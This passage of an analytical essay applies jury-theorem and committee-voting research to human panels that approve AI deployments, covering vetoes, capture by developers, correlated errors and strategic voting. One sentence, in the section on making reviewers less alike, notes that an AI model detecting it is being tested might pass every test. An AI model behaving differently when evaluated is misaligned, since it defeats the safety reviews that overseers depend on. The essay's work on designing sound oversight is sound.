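The two-of-three rule is thus nearly useless here, although it stopped 90 percent of unsafe systems when each reviewer could see every hazard. If each unsafe system has exactly one of the three hazards, giving every specialist a veto is better than the two-of-three rule at any loss ratio above 0.36, compared with 2.53 for interchangeable reviewers. The weighting formula doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that reviewers vote independently on an unsafe system. When there is only one hazard and Ana rightly refuses, Ben and Chloe are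 more likely to approve.

Votes should be pooled when reviewers are estimating the same thing from different angles. If each reviewer checks for a separate danger that alone would make the deployment unsafe, the system should have to pass every check, because a low risk of cyberattacks doesn't compensate for a high risk of helping someone build a pathogen.

In business investments, each component of a project is often an imperfect clue to whether the whole project is good, so it makes sense to add up reviewers' opinions. *Is Specialization Desirable in Committee Decision Making?* (Ben-Yashar, Koh and Nitzan, 2012) models a venture capital firm whose partners assess a startup's technology, market and management. The paper compares specialists, who each vote on the component they know best, with generalists, who each look at everything. Under majority voting, specialists do better than generalists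 who in effect rely on one component chosen at random. Generalists who weigh all the components equally can do better than specialists under some conditions. In both arrangements, excellent technology can make up for a mediocre marketing plan.

Specialist vetoes have two weaknesses. First, false alarms accumulate as the list of hazards grows. With ten specialists who each approve 90 percent of safe systems, only 35 percent of safe systems would pass. Second, each hazard has only one competent reviewer, however many specialists sign off. In the three-hazard example, a safe system is only 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to be approved unanimously, compared with 91 times as likely when three reviewers can each see everything.

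Assigning more than one reviewer to each hazard reduces both weaknesses. Suppose each hazard has a panel of three specialists who decide by two votes of three, and the deployment must pass all three panels, so that votes on one hazard can't offset votes on another. An unsafe system with one hazard now passes 9.8 percent of the time and a safe one 91.8 percent. Both rates are better than with single specialists who hold vetoes, but this structure needs nine reviewers instead of three.

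### Pressure on the veto-holder

One objection to a veto is that the developer knows whom to pressure. The developer might offer the veto-holder a better job, resubmit the proposal until the veto-holder gives in, or appoint somebody more lenient. The table shows how often an unsafe system would pass if the developer had captured some of the three reviewers, so that they always voted yes. The remaining reviewers have the running example's error rates, and all three can see every hazard.

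| Rule | Nobody captured | Ben captured | Ana captured | Ana and Ben captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana decides alone | 20% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Ana's veto plus one colleague | 7.2% | 20% | 36% | 100% |
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 4% | 4% | 20% |

Adding a veto to a quorum doesn't make the structure easier to capture. If Ana gives in, it is only as weak as a quorum with one captured member. Capture is a much stronger objection to a sole decision-maker, or to a veto-holder whose colleagues have stopped reading the proposals because they rely on the veto. It is also a stronger objection to relying on a lone specialist. If the developer captures Ana when only she can recognise the pathogen risk, the dangerous model passes 81 percent of the time, even though Ben and Chloe have vetoes.

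Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, argue that resistance to capture is itself a reason to have committees. In their model every expert sees the project's true value perfectly, so a second expert adds no information. An outsider who wants approval can offer each expert a reward, paid only if the project goes ahead. An expert accepts a harmful project when the reward, multiplied by that expert's corruptibility, exceeds the harm. Under unanimity the outsider must pay every expert, and the rewards must be large enough to sway the least corruptible one. In one numerical example, it takes five experts to make bribery unprofitable.

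This argument supports adding vetoes, but it leaves out honest mistakes, which make large unanimous panels refuse many safe systems. Name-Correa and Yildirim also consider cheaper protections. If the organisation hides which experts are reviewing the project, the outsider must spread its bribes over the whole pool, and in the same example a pool of 25 is enough to protect a single anonymous reviewer from bribery. Requiring experts to defend their approvals also helps, because a bad approval is hard to defend. Threats are harder to deter than bribes, since an outsider who gets its way never has to carry them out.

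*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) identifies a way to bribe a committee that decides by majority. The outsider promises a large reward to any member whose yes is decisive and a trivial one to the rest. Everyone votes yes, so no vote is decisive and the outsider pays almost nothing. This fails under unanimity, where every yes is decisive. By the same reasoning, a veto-holder on a majority panel can't be bought this way, because the veto-holder's yes is always necessary. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) likewise finds that requiring a larger majority and having diverse members make capture more expensive. In its model, larger committees are cheaper to capture, probably because extra members make each vote less likely to be decisive unless the rule requires all of them.

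A developer can also influence reviewers by choosing which tests to run. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models an interested party that designs the evidence and must publish the results. The best arrangement in the model is to let the most demanding member decide alone, because the interested party must then supply enough evidence to satisfy that member. Suppose half of all systems are safe. If the decision-maker requires 95 percent confidence that a system is safe, the developer's best strategy gets every safe system and about 5 percent of unsafe ones approved. If the required confidence falls to 80 percent, the share of unsafe systems approved rises to 25 percent.

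Akkar's advice about sole decision-makers is the opposite of Name-Correa and Yildirim's because Akkar's model leaves out bribery and theirs leaves out the strategic choice of evidence. Giving the most demanding reviewer a veto, while still requiring other approvals, partly addresses both concerns. Akkar's result also assumes that the developer can't hide an unfavorable test, and that members don't expect one another to keep investigating once the developer's evidence would satisfy the most demanding of them.

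### Binding and advisory refusals

An organisation can soften a veto by letting someone overrule it. Suppose again that all reviewers can see every hazard and Ana has a veto, but that Dan, who has the same error rates, hears appeals. If he can overrule Ana only when Ben and Chloe have both approved, the share of unsafe systems that pass rises from 7.2 to 7.8 percent, and the share of safe ones from 89.1 to 96.4 percent. That is worthwhile unless the loss ratio is above about 11. If Dan can overturn any refusal, however, 25.8 percent of unsafe systems pass, which is more than with a single reviewer.

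Giving Dan an ordinary vote under a three-of-four rule works better than even the limited appeal. It approves almost as many safe systems and only about a third as many unsafe ones. The figures for appeals also assume that Dan judges each appeal on its merits. If he approves every appeal because he wants the product released, the limited appeal turns the veto back into a two-of-three quorum, and the general appeal approves everything.

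When a specialist's objection can be appealed, the rate of wrongful approvals depends on who hears the appeal. In the three-hazard example, if another specialist in the disputed hazard can lift a lone objection, unsafe systems pass 32 percent of the time. That rises to 78 percent if the appeal goes to a manager who can't recognise the hazard and therefore approves 90 percent of appeals. Safe systems pass 95 percent of the time in either case, so sending appeals to the manager adds wrongful approvals without letting more safe systems through.

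## Correlated judgments: why extra reviewers add less than they seem to

Most of the error rates calculated so far are correct only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who read the same test report, work for the same company and learned the same methods will often miss the same danger. Extra reviewers then catch fewer dangers than those rates imply, and the shortfall is largest under unanimity, which looks like the safest rule.

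### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. His theorem covers groups that choose between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. It has two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

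If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote in an odd-sized group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. When each voter is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time in a group of three, 94.2 percent in a group of five and 98.8 percent in a group of eleven.

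Two good reviewers will often agree because both tend to approve safe systems and refuse unsafe ones. That agreement is harmless, but the second reviewer adds less protection if, among unsafe systems alone, Chloe is more likely to approve the ones Ben approves. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this, because people who never influence one another still make correlated judgments if something else influences them all, such as a witness report or a shared method (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). The common influence may have nothing to do with the case. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who all become more lenient in sunny weather.

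### One shared judgment

The simplest way to add correlation is to suppose that, with probability *c*, all the reviewers repeat one shared judgment, which is as reliable as any single reviewer's. Otherwise they judge separately. The chance that the panel approves is then

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (the chance that an independent panel approves)

where *p* is *a* for a safe system and *b* for an unsafe one. In this model *c* is also the correlation between any two reviewers' votes on systems of the same kind, so 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always agree. With *c* at 0.3, three reviewers under unanimity approve an unsafe system with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.066. Nobody has measured *c* for the people who review AI deployments, so the table gives a range.

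| Correlation *c* | Unanimity of three: unsafe approved | Unanimity of three: safe approved | Two of three: unsafe approved | Two of three: safe approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 74.6% | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 78.0% | 13.3% | 95.0% |
| 0.6 | 12.3% | 83.2% | 16.2% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |

Correlation makes every rule perform more like a single reviewer. Unanimity can lose the most, and even a *c* of 0.1 more than triples its wrongful approvals. However, it also approves more safe systems as *c* rises, because the reviewers' false alarms coincide more often.

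Under unanimity, the share of unsafe systems approved cannot fall below *c* × *b*, which is 6 percent when *c* is 0.3, because an extra reviewer repeats any mistaken approval the reviewers share. Going from three reviewers to ten lowers wrongful approvals only from 6.6 to 6.0 percent, while the share of safe systems approved drops from 78 to 51 percent. Two independent reviewers who must both agree would approve 4 percent of unsafe systems, fewer than any number of these correlated reviewers would. The same floor applies to a chain in which every level must approve.

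A five-member panel that tolerates one dissenter still performs better than a unanimous panel of three. With *c* at 0.3, the five-member panel approves 6.5 percent of unsafe systems and 91.3 percent of safe ones. Its advantage is now almost entirely that it wrongly refuses fewer safe systems.

Correlation also lowers the highest loss ratio at which a panel's unanimous approval justifies deployment. Three independent yeses favor safety by a factor of 91, but three yeses with *c* at 0.3 favor it by only 12. An organization with a loss ratio of 50 could therefore rely on three independent approvals, but should refuse a system whose three approvals are correlated at that level. The point at which unanimity becomes better than two of three stays at 2.53, because in this model a split vote can happen only when the reviewers have judged separately.

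In the model with five reviewers, a four-to-one vote for approval favors safety by a factor of 51, but a unanimous vote does so by only 11, because the lone dissent shows that the reviewers judged separately. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes a similar finding by Shapley and Grofman that, under certain patterns of correlation, a rule that sometimes counts an additional yes against a proposal can be more reliable than majority voting. No organisation should adopt such a rule, since a developer could easily arrange a token dissent. But a unanimous vote from a large panel is weaker evidence than it looks if nobody knows whether the members worked separately.

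Panels that average numerical estimates have the same problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If all the estimates are equally precise and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of *n* estimates is as precise as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.9 independent reviewers, ten are equivalent to 2.7, and no number is equivalent to more than 3.3.

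### When pairs of reviewers share blind spots

How often a panel errs depends on more than the correlation between pairs of reviewers. Suppose 10 percent of unsafe systems fool only Ana and Ben, another 10 percent fool only Ben and Chloe, and another 10 percent fool only Ana and Chloe. Each reviewer still approves 20 percent of unsafe systems, and the correlation between any two is 0.375. A two-of-three rule approves 30 percent of unsafe systems, which is worse than a single reviewer, while unanimity approves none. In the shared-judgment model with the same correlation, two of three approves 14 percent and unanimity approves 8 percent.

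Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, model votes as correlated in pairs, with no further correlation among three or more. Their formula implies that a majority of three jurors is more accurate than one juror only if the correlation is below one third.

Whether correlation reduces accuracy depends on the voting quota. Kaniovski and Zaigraev showed in 2011, as Pivato notes, that correlation has no effect at a certain quota, but makes a correct verdict less likely below it and more likely above it. If votes are correlated only in pairs, this quota is 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*, where *n* is the number of jurors and *p* is each juror's chance of being right. For six jurors who are each right 80 percent of the time, it is five votes. Being unaffected by correlation doesn't make five votes a good quota, since if the six jurors are independent, at least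 five are right 66 percent of the time, whereas at least four are right 90 percent of the time.

Kaniovski and Zaigraev also found that a jury under unanimity is always less competent than a single juror. They count a verdict as correct only if enough jurors vote for it, so a jury that must be unanimous is right only when every member is. In a deployment review, a split vote leads to a refusal, which is the correct outcome for an unsafe system. Their finding is therefore compatible with the low rate of wrongful approvals in the table.

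Even with split votes counted as refusals, unanimity can lower overall accuracy. Suppose half of all systems are safe and each of three independent reviewers judges both kinds correctly 80 percent of the time. Under unanimity, the panel refuses 99.2 percent of unsafe systems but approves only 51.2 percent of safe ones, so it is right in 75.2 percent of cases, less often than a single reviewer. If *c* rises to 0.3, overall accuracy improves to 76.6 percent, but wrongful approvals rise from 0.8 to 6.6 percent of unsafe systems. Overall accuracy alone would therefore make correlation look like an improvement.

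An organisation might know how reliable each reviewer is but know nothing about how their errors overlap. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) asked which strategy gives the best guarantee under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible actions and two possible states, such as approving or refusing a system that is either safe or unsafe, that strategy is to use one source and ignore the rest.

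In the running example, if the reviewers' errors overlap in the worst way, a two-of-three rule could approve 30 percent of unsafe systems and only 85 percent of safe ones. Unanimity could approve 20 percent of unsafe systems and 70 percent of safe ones. A single reviewer approves 20 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones, which is at least as good as either rule on both counts. An organisation that knows anything about how its reviewers work can usually rule out this worst case, but it cannot count on a second reviewer helping unless it knows something about how the reviewers' errors overlap.

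### Opinion leaders and large groups

Reviewers may also defer to one respected person. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) presents two models of majority decisions in which voters' judgments depend on one another. In the opinion-leader model, as described in *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024), each voter separately follows the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgment.

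*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, covers the case of voters who sometimes follow a leader instead of judging for themselves. When the leader is wrong, the majority is right only if more than half of the voters don't follow and judge correctly. If the leader and the voters' own judgments are each right with probability *p*, a large group therefore approaches certainty of being right only when the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). If *p* is 80 percent, the limit is 37.5 percent. Karge and colleagues extended the result to groups whose members differ in ability and may be malicious, provided that the average member still favors the correct option.

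Under unanimity, an opinion leader does less damage than a judgment that everyone shares. If Ben and Chloe each follow Ana with probability 0.3, all three approve an unsafe system with probability 0.2 × 0.44² = 0.039. Every further reviewer who must agree cuts this probability by more than half, because each has a separate chance of rejecting a system that Ana wrongly approves. Deference can even help when the leader is a better judge than the followers. Pivato cites work by the philosopher David Estlund showing that opinion leaders sometimes make a majority more reliable.

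Other results concern very large groups. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion holds if the average covariance between voters (how far their votes move together) is small enough. Pivato proved a more general version, which requires the average covariance to shrink towards zero as the group grows. In the shared-judgment model it never shrinks, so the floor on wrongful approvals remains. Sven Berg in 1993 and Ladha in 1995 also studied contagion, in which opinions spread from voter to voter. In one of their models, a large group never approaches certainty, though it is more reliable than an individual. These theorems offer little reassurance about a panel of five, which is too small for the effect of a modest correlation to disappear.

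### Shared evidence sets a limit

The evidence is probably the most important influence that reviewers of a deployment share. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, revised Condorcet's jury theorem to account for this. Instead of each juror getting a separate clue to the truth, as in the original model, the truth produces one body of evidence, and jurors differ only in how they interpret it. Their votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone.

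The same evidence may mislead every juror, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. As the jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the one an ideal reader of the evidence would give. The chance that the majority is correct therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and adding jurors can't raise it beyond that.

Suppose a test report looks clean for 95 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. A clean report then raises the odds of safety by a factor of 9.5, and no panel that relies on the report alone can learn more than that. If the loss ratio is above 9.5, a panel of any size should refuse the system. A stricter quorum wouldn't help, because reviewers can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one with the same clean report, so the rule would refuse both at the same rate. The later version of the paper, Dietrich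 and List (2004), has a similar result for courts, that a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt if the standard of reasonable doubt is demanding enough.

Reviewers may bring different knowledge to a decision. Dietrich and List allow for this by defining the evidence as everything available to the jury, including what its members learn from discussion. A reviewer can therefore raise the limit by adding new knowledge to that pool, but not by only rereading the report.

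Dietrich and Spiekermann reach a similar limit by dividing problems into easy ones, where each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and hard ones, where misleading evidence or circumstances make each person more likely to be wrong. Their example of a hard problem is a diagnosis by a team of doctors whose pregnancy test has given a false negative. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy.

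If nine cases in ten are easy, and reviewers are right 80 percent of the time on those but 20 percent of the time on hard cases, where the evidence misleads, a single reviewer is right 74 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 82 percent of the time, and no majority panel, however large, can exceed 90 percent. On the hard cases, extra reviewers make the panel more likely to be wrong, and a majority of three is right only 10 percent of the time, half as often as one reviewer.

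### Making reviewers less alike

Reducing the correlation between reviewers can lower wrongful approvals further than adding reviewers can. Three reviewers under unanimity approve 2.7 percent of unsafe systems when *c* is 0.1, while no unanimous panel of any size gets below 6 percent when *c* is 0.3. How to reduce the correlation depends on what the reviewers have in common.

| What the reviewers share | What would reduce the correlation | Cost |
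| --- | --- | --- |
| The same test results | A second team designs and runs its own tests | More computing, staff and delay; more people with access to an unreleased model |
| The same briefing | Reviewers read the underlying results and record a verdict before they see the summary | Many more hours per review; some reviewers may misread technical data |
| The same employer | Some reviewers come from outside, with pay that doesn't depend on the verdict | Confidentiality arrangements; less knowledge of the system |
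| The same training | Reviewers come from different fields or use different methods | Some may be less accurate on their own; disagreements take longer to resolve |

These remedies address different problems. An outside reviewer who reads only the developer's test report is less exposed to pressure from the developer, but is still limited to what the report contains. When the main worry is that the tests might be misleading, running new tests helps more than adding people to read the same results.

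New tests can also share a flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate virus test on the same patient, whose physiology could make all the tests unreliable. Similarly, an AI model that detects when it is being tested might pass all its tests, whoever designed them.

A less accurate reviewer can be valuable if their errors are independent of the other reviewers' errors. Suppose Ana and Ben still share a judgment with probability 0.3, but Chloe works separately and approves 30 percent of unsafe systems instead of 20 percent. Under unanimity, the panel approves 2.6 percent of unsafe systems, compared with 6.6 percent if Chloe approved only 20 percent but shared the others' judgment with that same probability. Having the independent Chloe on the panel slightly reduces the share of safe systems approved, from 78 to 75 percent.

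Another option is to keep the same reviewers but change how their votes count. Pivato describes an argument by Guillermo Owen that an indirect vote, like an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one when voters within each subgroup are correlated. Suppose a panel of five has three colleagues who always agree with one another and two independent outsiders. Under a three-of-five rule, the colleagues decide every case, so the panel does no better than one reviewer, approving 20 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones. If the colleagues share a single vote and approval requires two votes of three, the panel approves 10.4 percent of unsafe systems and 97.2 percent of safe ones.

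Discussion makes reviewers' judgments more alike, but that isn't always a reason to discourage it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sharing sources gives each person a broader basis for judgment, which usually makes them more accurate, though discussion can also spread bad evidence. Recording first verdicts before the discussion would preserve a record of what each reviewer thought beforehand and help prevent reviewers from copying votes they can see.

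Correlation may also build up on a standing panel. Kaniovski and Zaigraev model jurors who begin independently and improve with practice, but their growing competence also strengthens consensus, which then lowers competence. With the baseline settings, juries of three or five eventually do worse than one person who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can do better. This result depends on the assumed feedback, so it isn't evidence about any real committee. If the feedback occurs, rotating members would limit it, but the panel would lose experienced reviewers.

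### Reviewers who err on different cases

Correlation can also be negative, meaning that reviewers make the same mistake less often than they would by chance. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have the usual error rates but no two of them ever err on the same system, a two-of-three rule makes no errors, because the other two reviewers outvote every mistake. Unanimity also stops every unsafe system, but it refuses 30 percent of safe ones, because each reviewer's false alarms fall on different systems. A panel therefore gets the full benefit of negative correlation only under a rule that allows a dissenter to be outvoted.

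Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved that as a group grows, its majority vote still becomes almost certain to be correct if the covariances between voters add up to zero or less and average accuracy doesn't fall towards one half too quickly. But negative correlation is rare, and harder to maintain as a panel grows. If each reviewer approves 20 percent of unsafe systems, at most five reviewers can have errors that never overlap.

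Negative correlation doesn't make up for reviewers who miss most dangers. In the earlier three-hazard example, each specialist could recognise only one hazard. If the hazards are equally common, the correlation between two specialists' votes on unsafe systems is about −0.25, nearly the same as for the three reviewers whose errors never overlap. Yet a two-of-three rule approves 85 percent of unsafe systems, because each specialist approves two thirds of them. Diversity helps a majority rule most when every reviewer can recognise every hazard but each uses a different method, such as running tests, inspecting the model's internal workings or studying how people have misused earlier models.

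## Reviewers who adapt to the rule and to each other

A reviewer's error rates may change if she understands the rule, though the calculations so far have treated them as fixed. She may vote against her own findings, or spend less time on her review, because of what she expects her colleagues to do.

### Why a doubter may approve under unanimity

Suppose release requires every reviewer's approval, and Ana's tests turned up something worrying. If anyone else refuses, her vote changes nothing. It matters only when all the others approve, and in that case they probably found nothing wrong, which is evidence of safety. So Ana should ask whether she would still refuse if she knew that everyone else's results were clean. With enough colleagues, she might approve despite her own results.

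Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting, in which people vote according to their own findings, can fail to be a Nash equilibrium in their model even when all the voters want the same thing. This means that somebody could do better by voting differently. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the idea to juries. A conviction needs every juror's vote, so it corresponds to an approval here, and convicting an innocent person corresponds to a wrongful approval. They found that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

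In the running example with a loss ratio of 5, a panel of three is small enough for sincere voting. Two approvals and Ana's bad result together favor safety by a factor of 2.53, which is below 5, so she refuses. A fourth reviewer's approval multiplies that factor by 4.5, to 11.4, so a reviewer with a bad result who expects her colleagues to vote sincerely should approve.

If every doubter approved, however, approvals would carry no information, and Ana would have reason to refuse again. The panel is in equilibrium when doubters approve with a probability *m* that leaves each of them indifferent between the two votes. Each reviewer then approves a safe system with probability 0.9 + 0.1*m* and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 + 0.8*m*, and *m* solves

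(1 ÷ 8) × [(0.9 + 0.1*m*) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*m*)]^(*n* − 1) = 5

The left side is a pivotal doubter's evidence, which consists of her own bad result and the other reviewers' *n* − 1 approvals. With twelve reviewers, *m* is 0.61. Each reviewer then approves 69 percent of unsafe systems instead of 20 percent, and about 1.1 percent of unsafe systems are approved by all twelve.

| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Chance that a doubter approves | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Safe systems approved if everyone voted sincerely |
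| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0% | 0.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.5% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 31% | 0.8% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 61% | 1.1% | 62.0% | 28.2% |
| Very many | near 100% | 1.5% | 59.0% | near 0% |

Adding a fourth reviewer reduces wrongful approvals, but panels of seven or more approve more unsafe systems than a panel of three. A panel of twelve costs four times as much as one of three, and it wrongly approves and wrongly rejects more systems.

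Twelve sincere reviewers would do worse than twelve strategic ones, so strategic voting isn't the cause of the poor result. Sincere reviewers would approve almost no unsafe systems but refuse 72 percent of safe ones. At a loss ratio of 5, they would achieve 28 percent of the maximum gain, which comes from approving every safe system and no unsafe one. Twelve strategic reviewers achieve 56 percent, and three reviewers achieve 69 percent.

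The twelve could also settle into a different equilibrium, in which three vote according to their findings and nine approve regardless of what they find. The error rates are then the same as for a panel of three. This does no harm if everybody knows about it, but an executive who sees twelve signatures may believe that any of the twelve would have stopped the release if they had found a problem.

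The argument assumes that Ana's colleagues judged independently. If the other eleven all relied on one test report and Ana ran her own test, their approvals may amount to a single piece of evidence. In that case the factor is 4.5 ÷ 8, or 0.56, and she should refuse. A doubter who overlooks this correlation will defer too readily. The model also assumes that Ana cares only about whether the decision is right. If she expects blame for approving a system despite a concern she put in writing, she has another reason to refuse.

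### When sincere voting is rational

In the twelve-reviewer example, reviewers have reason not to vote sincerely because unanimity is the wrong rule for a panel of that size at a loss ratio of 5. Sah's formula gives a best quorum of eight. Under that rule, Ana's vote decides the outcome only when exactly seven of her eleven colleagues approve. If her own result is bad, the panel has seven good results and five bad ones, which favor safety by a factor of only 1.1. If her result is good, the panel has eight good results and four bad ones, and the factor is 41. The loss ratio lies between these two factors, so she should vote according to her own result. This panel approves 0.06 percent of unsafe systems and 99.6 percent of safe ones.

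The same reasoning applies to any panel of equally able reviewers. The best quorum is the smallest number of good results that justifies deployment, so a pivotal reviewer's own result determines whether the evidence is strong enough. An organisation that chooses its quorum to suit its loss ratio therefore gives its reviewers no reason to vote against their findings. The reviewers don't need to agree exactly about the stakes either. With a quorum of eight out of twelve, anyone whose loss ratio is between 1.1 and 41 will vote sincerely.

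If the rule is too lax, reviewers become stricter. At a loss ratio of 5, a three-member panel should require all three approvals. If it requires only two, reviewers with a good result still refuse approval about 11 percent of the time in equilibrium. The panel then approves 8.3 percent of unsafe systems instead of 10.4 percent, and 89 percent of safe ones instead of 97 percent. Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien write in *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation* that Sah and Stiglitz predicted a similar adjustment, with reviewers setting themselves a higher standard in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, than in a hierarchy. In the two-of-three example, the adjustment raises the panel's net gain only from 45 to 48 percent of the maximum, while unanimity would achieve 69 percent.

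When reviewers differ in ability, voting against one's findings can even make the committee more accurate. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a three-member committee in which one member is always right and the other two are right two thirds of the time. If everyone votes sincerely under majority rule, the committee is right in eight cases out of nine. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, the member who is always right decides every case, so the committee is always right too.

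They also prove that the best quorum is the same whether the members are strategic, sincere or a mixture. An organisation can therefore choose its quorum without knowing how sophisticated its reviewers are. The proof assumes each member only leans one way or the other. It fails when members can be more or less certain, because a strategic member can then change how much certainty she requires before voting yes.

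### Discussion before the vote

In these models the reviewers vote without speaking to one another, which few real panels do. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argued that unanimity is defensible under more realistic assumptions, including limited communication through a non-binding straw poll before the real vote.

Suppose the twelve reviewers hold such a poll, and each has a loss ratio of 5. Nobody has a reason to lie, since they all want the same decision on the same evidence. If at least eight report good results, all twelve vote to approve, and otherwise they refuse. The formal rule is still unanimity, but the panel now has the error rates of an eight-of-twelve quorum.

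Coughlan's other addition was the mistrial, in which a split jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, so a lone vote against conviction doesn't end the case. A deployment review would work the same way if a split vote led to more tests and a fresh panel. A doubter would then have less reason to approve, because refusing a safe system would only delay it. Coughlan found general conditions under which either addition makes sincere voting an equilibrium again and unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

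The straw poll works less well when reviewers disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) has a jury example that also applies to reviewers. Suppose Ana and Chloe want to approve a system only if all three reviewers found nothing wrong, while Ben wants to approve it if at least one found nothing wrong. Ben has found a problem. His report in the poll changes the outcome only if Ana and Chloe both found nothing, and in that case he wants the system approved, so he reports that he found nothing too.

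This lie carries no risk under unanimity, because Ben can still block the release with his own vote if the others' reports alarm him. It can backfire under majority rule if he doesn't know how cautious his colleagues are. If both are as lenient as he is and both found problems, his false report could persuade them to approve a system he wants to refuse. Suppose safe and unsafe systems are equally common and each result is right 80 percent of the time. By the conditions in the example, everyone then reports honestly under majority rule if each colleague has between about a 36 and 64 percent chance of being the cautious type.

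Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, in a wide class of settings, fully honest discussion under unanimity requires everyone to know that all the members have identical preferences. One consequence is that a review board that makes members declare their leanings before the discussion removes the uncertainty that kept them honest under majority rule. But in the model, no statement can be checked. A reviewer who ran tests usually leaves logs, and hiding a bad result that a colleague could look up is much riskier than slanting an opinion. The result therefore applies better to judgments such as "this safeguard seems adequate" than to measurements.

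With unrestricted discussion, the choice of quorum may matter very little. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, compare the outcomes a group could reach under each voting rule if its members could talk in any way they liked. All the rules short of unanimity allow the same outcomes, whatever the members know or want, and unanimity allows only some of them. In the proof, the members settle on a decision in discussion and then all vote for it. Unless the rule requires unanimity, no single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently.

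Gerardi and Yariv note in *Deliberation and Voting Rules* that the equivalence depends on everybody voting the same way after the discussion, so a member may vote for an option she dislikes because her vote won't change the outcome. They show that the equivalence still holds when members never use a vote that could only hurt them, provided that no member favors one option regardless of the evidence. But it only covers which outcomes are possible, so two panels with different quorums could still reach different ones.

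When a decision must be unanimous and reviewers have different preferences, it may help to let them deliberate in smaller groups. In *Subgroup deliberation and voting*, Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran model a jury of "hawks" and "doves", who need different amounts of evidence to convict. Letting each type confer separately before the vote can leave everyone better off than voting without discussion. It can also work better than a meeting of the whole jury, although that comparison allows the full meeting only a few simple strategies. People are more open with colleagues who share their standards, and in this model the added honesty outweighs the loss from dividing the group.

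### Who does the work

A reviewer also chooses how carefully to look. Thorough testing of an AI model takes weeks of the reviewer's effort, but everyone shares the benefit. Suppose again that the loss ratio is 5. If Ana approves without looking on a panel of three that must be unanimous, the organisation loses 7.9 percent of the maximum gain. If she does the same on a panel of twelve with the best quorum, it loses only 0.5 percent. A reviewer who would work hard on the small panel may decide that her effort is wasted on the large one.

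When twelve strategic reviewers must approve unanimously, a reviewer with doubts is indifferent between approving and refusing, so a reviewer who approves without investigating does exactly as well as one who investigates. If investigating takes any effort, no reviewer has a reason to do it while the others behave as the equilibrium assumes. The 1.1 percent figure for wrongful approvals therefore holds only if investigating takes no effort.

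*Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) shows that a rule close to unanimity can be the best one only if each member's information is accurate enough. Under unanimity, a reviewer's work affects the decision only when all the others approve. If each reviewer approves 90 percent of safe systems, eleven colleagues all approve a safe system 31 percent of the time. If each approves 99 percent, they all approve it 90 percent of the time. Good evidence therefore makes reviewers' votes more reliable and gives them more reason to investigate. An organisation with crude tests has less reason to require unanimity, even though those tests may be why it wanted the extra protection.

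*A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) describes numerical examples by Mukhopadhaya in which large committees do worse than small ones because their members investigate only some of the time. The same can happen in the running example. Suppose the effort of investigating is as bad for a reviewer as losing 7 percent of the maximum gain, and the members pool their findings and make the best decision based on them. On a panel of five, the fifth investigation adds 7.3 percent, so all five can be willing to investigate, and the panel achieves 88 percent of the maximum. On a panel of twelve, there is an equilibrium in which each member investigates with probability 0.41. That gives nearly five investigations on average, but the number varies from case to case, and the panel achieves only 83 percent.

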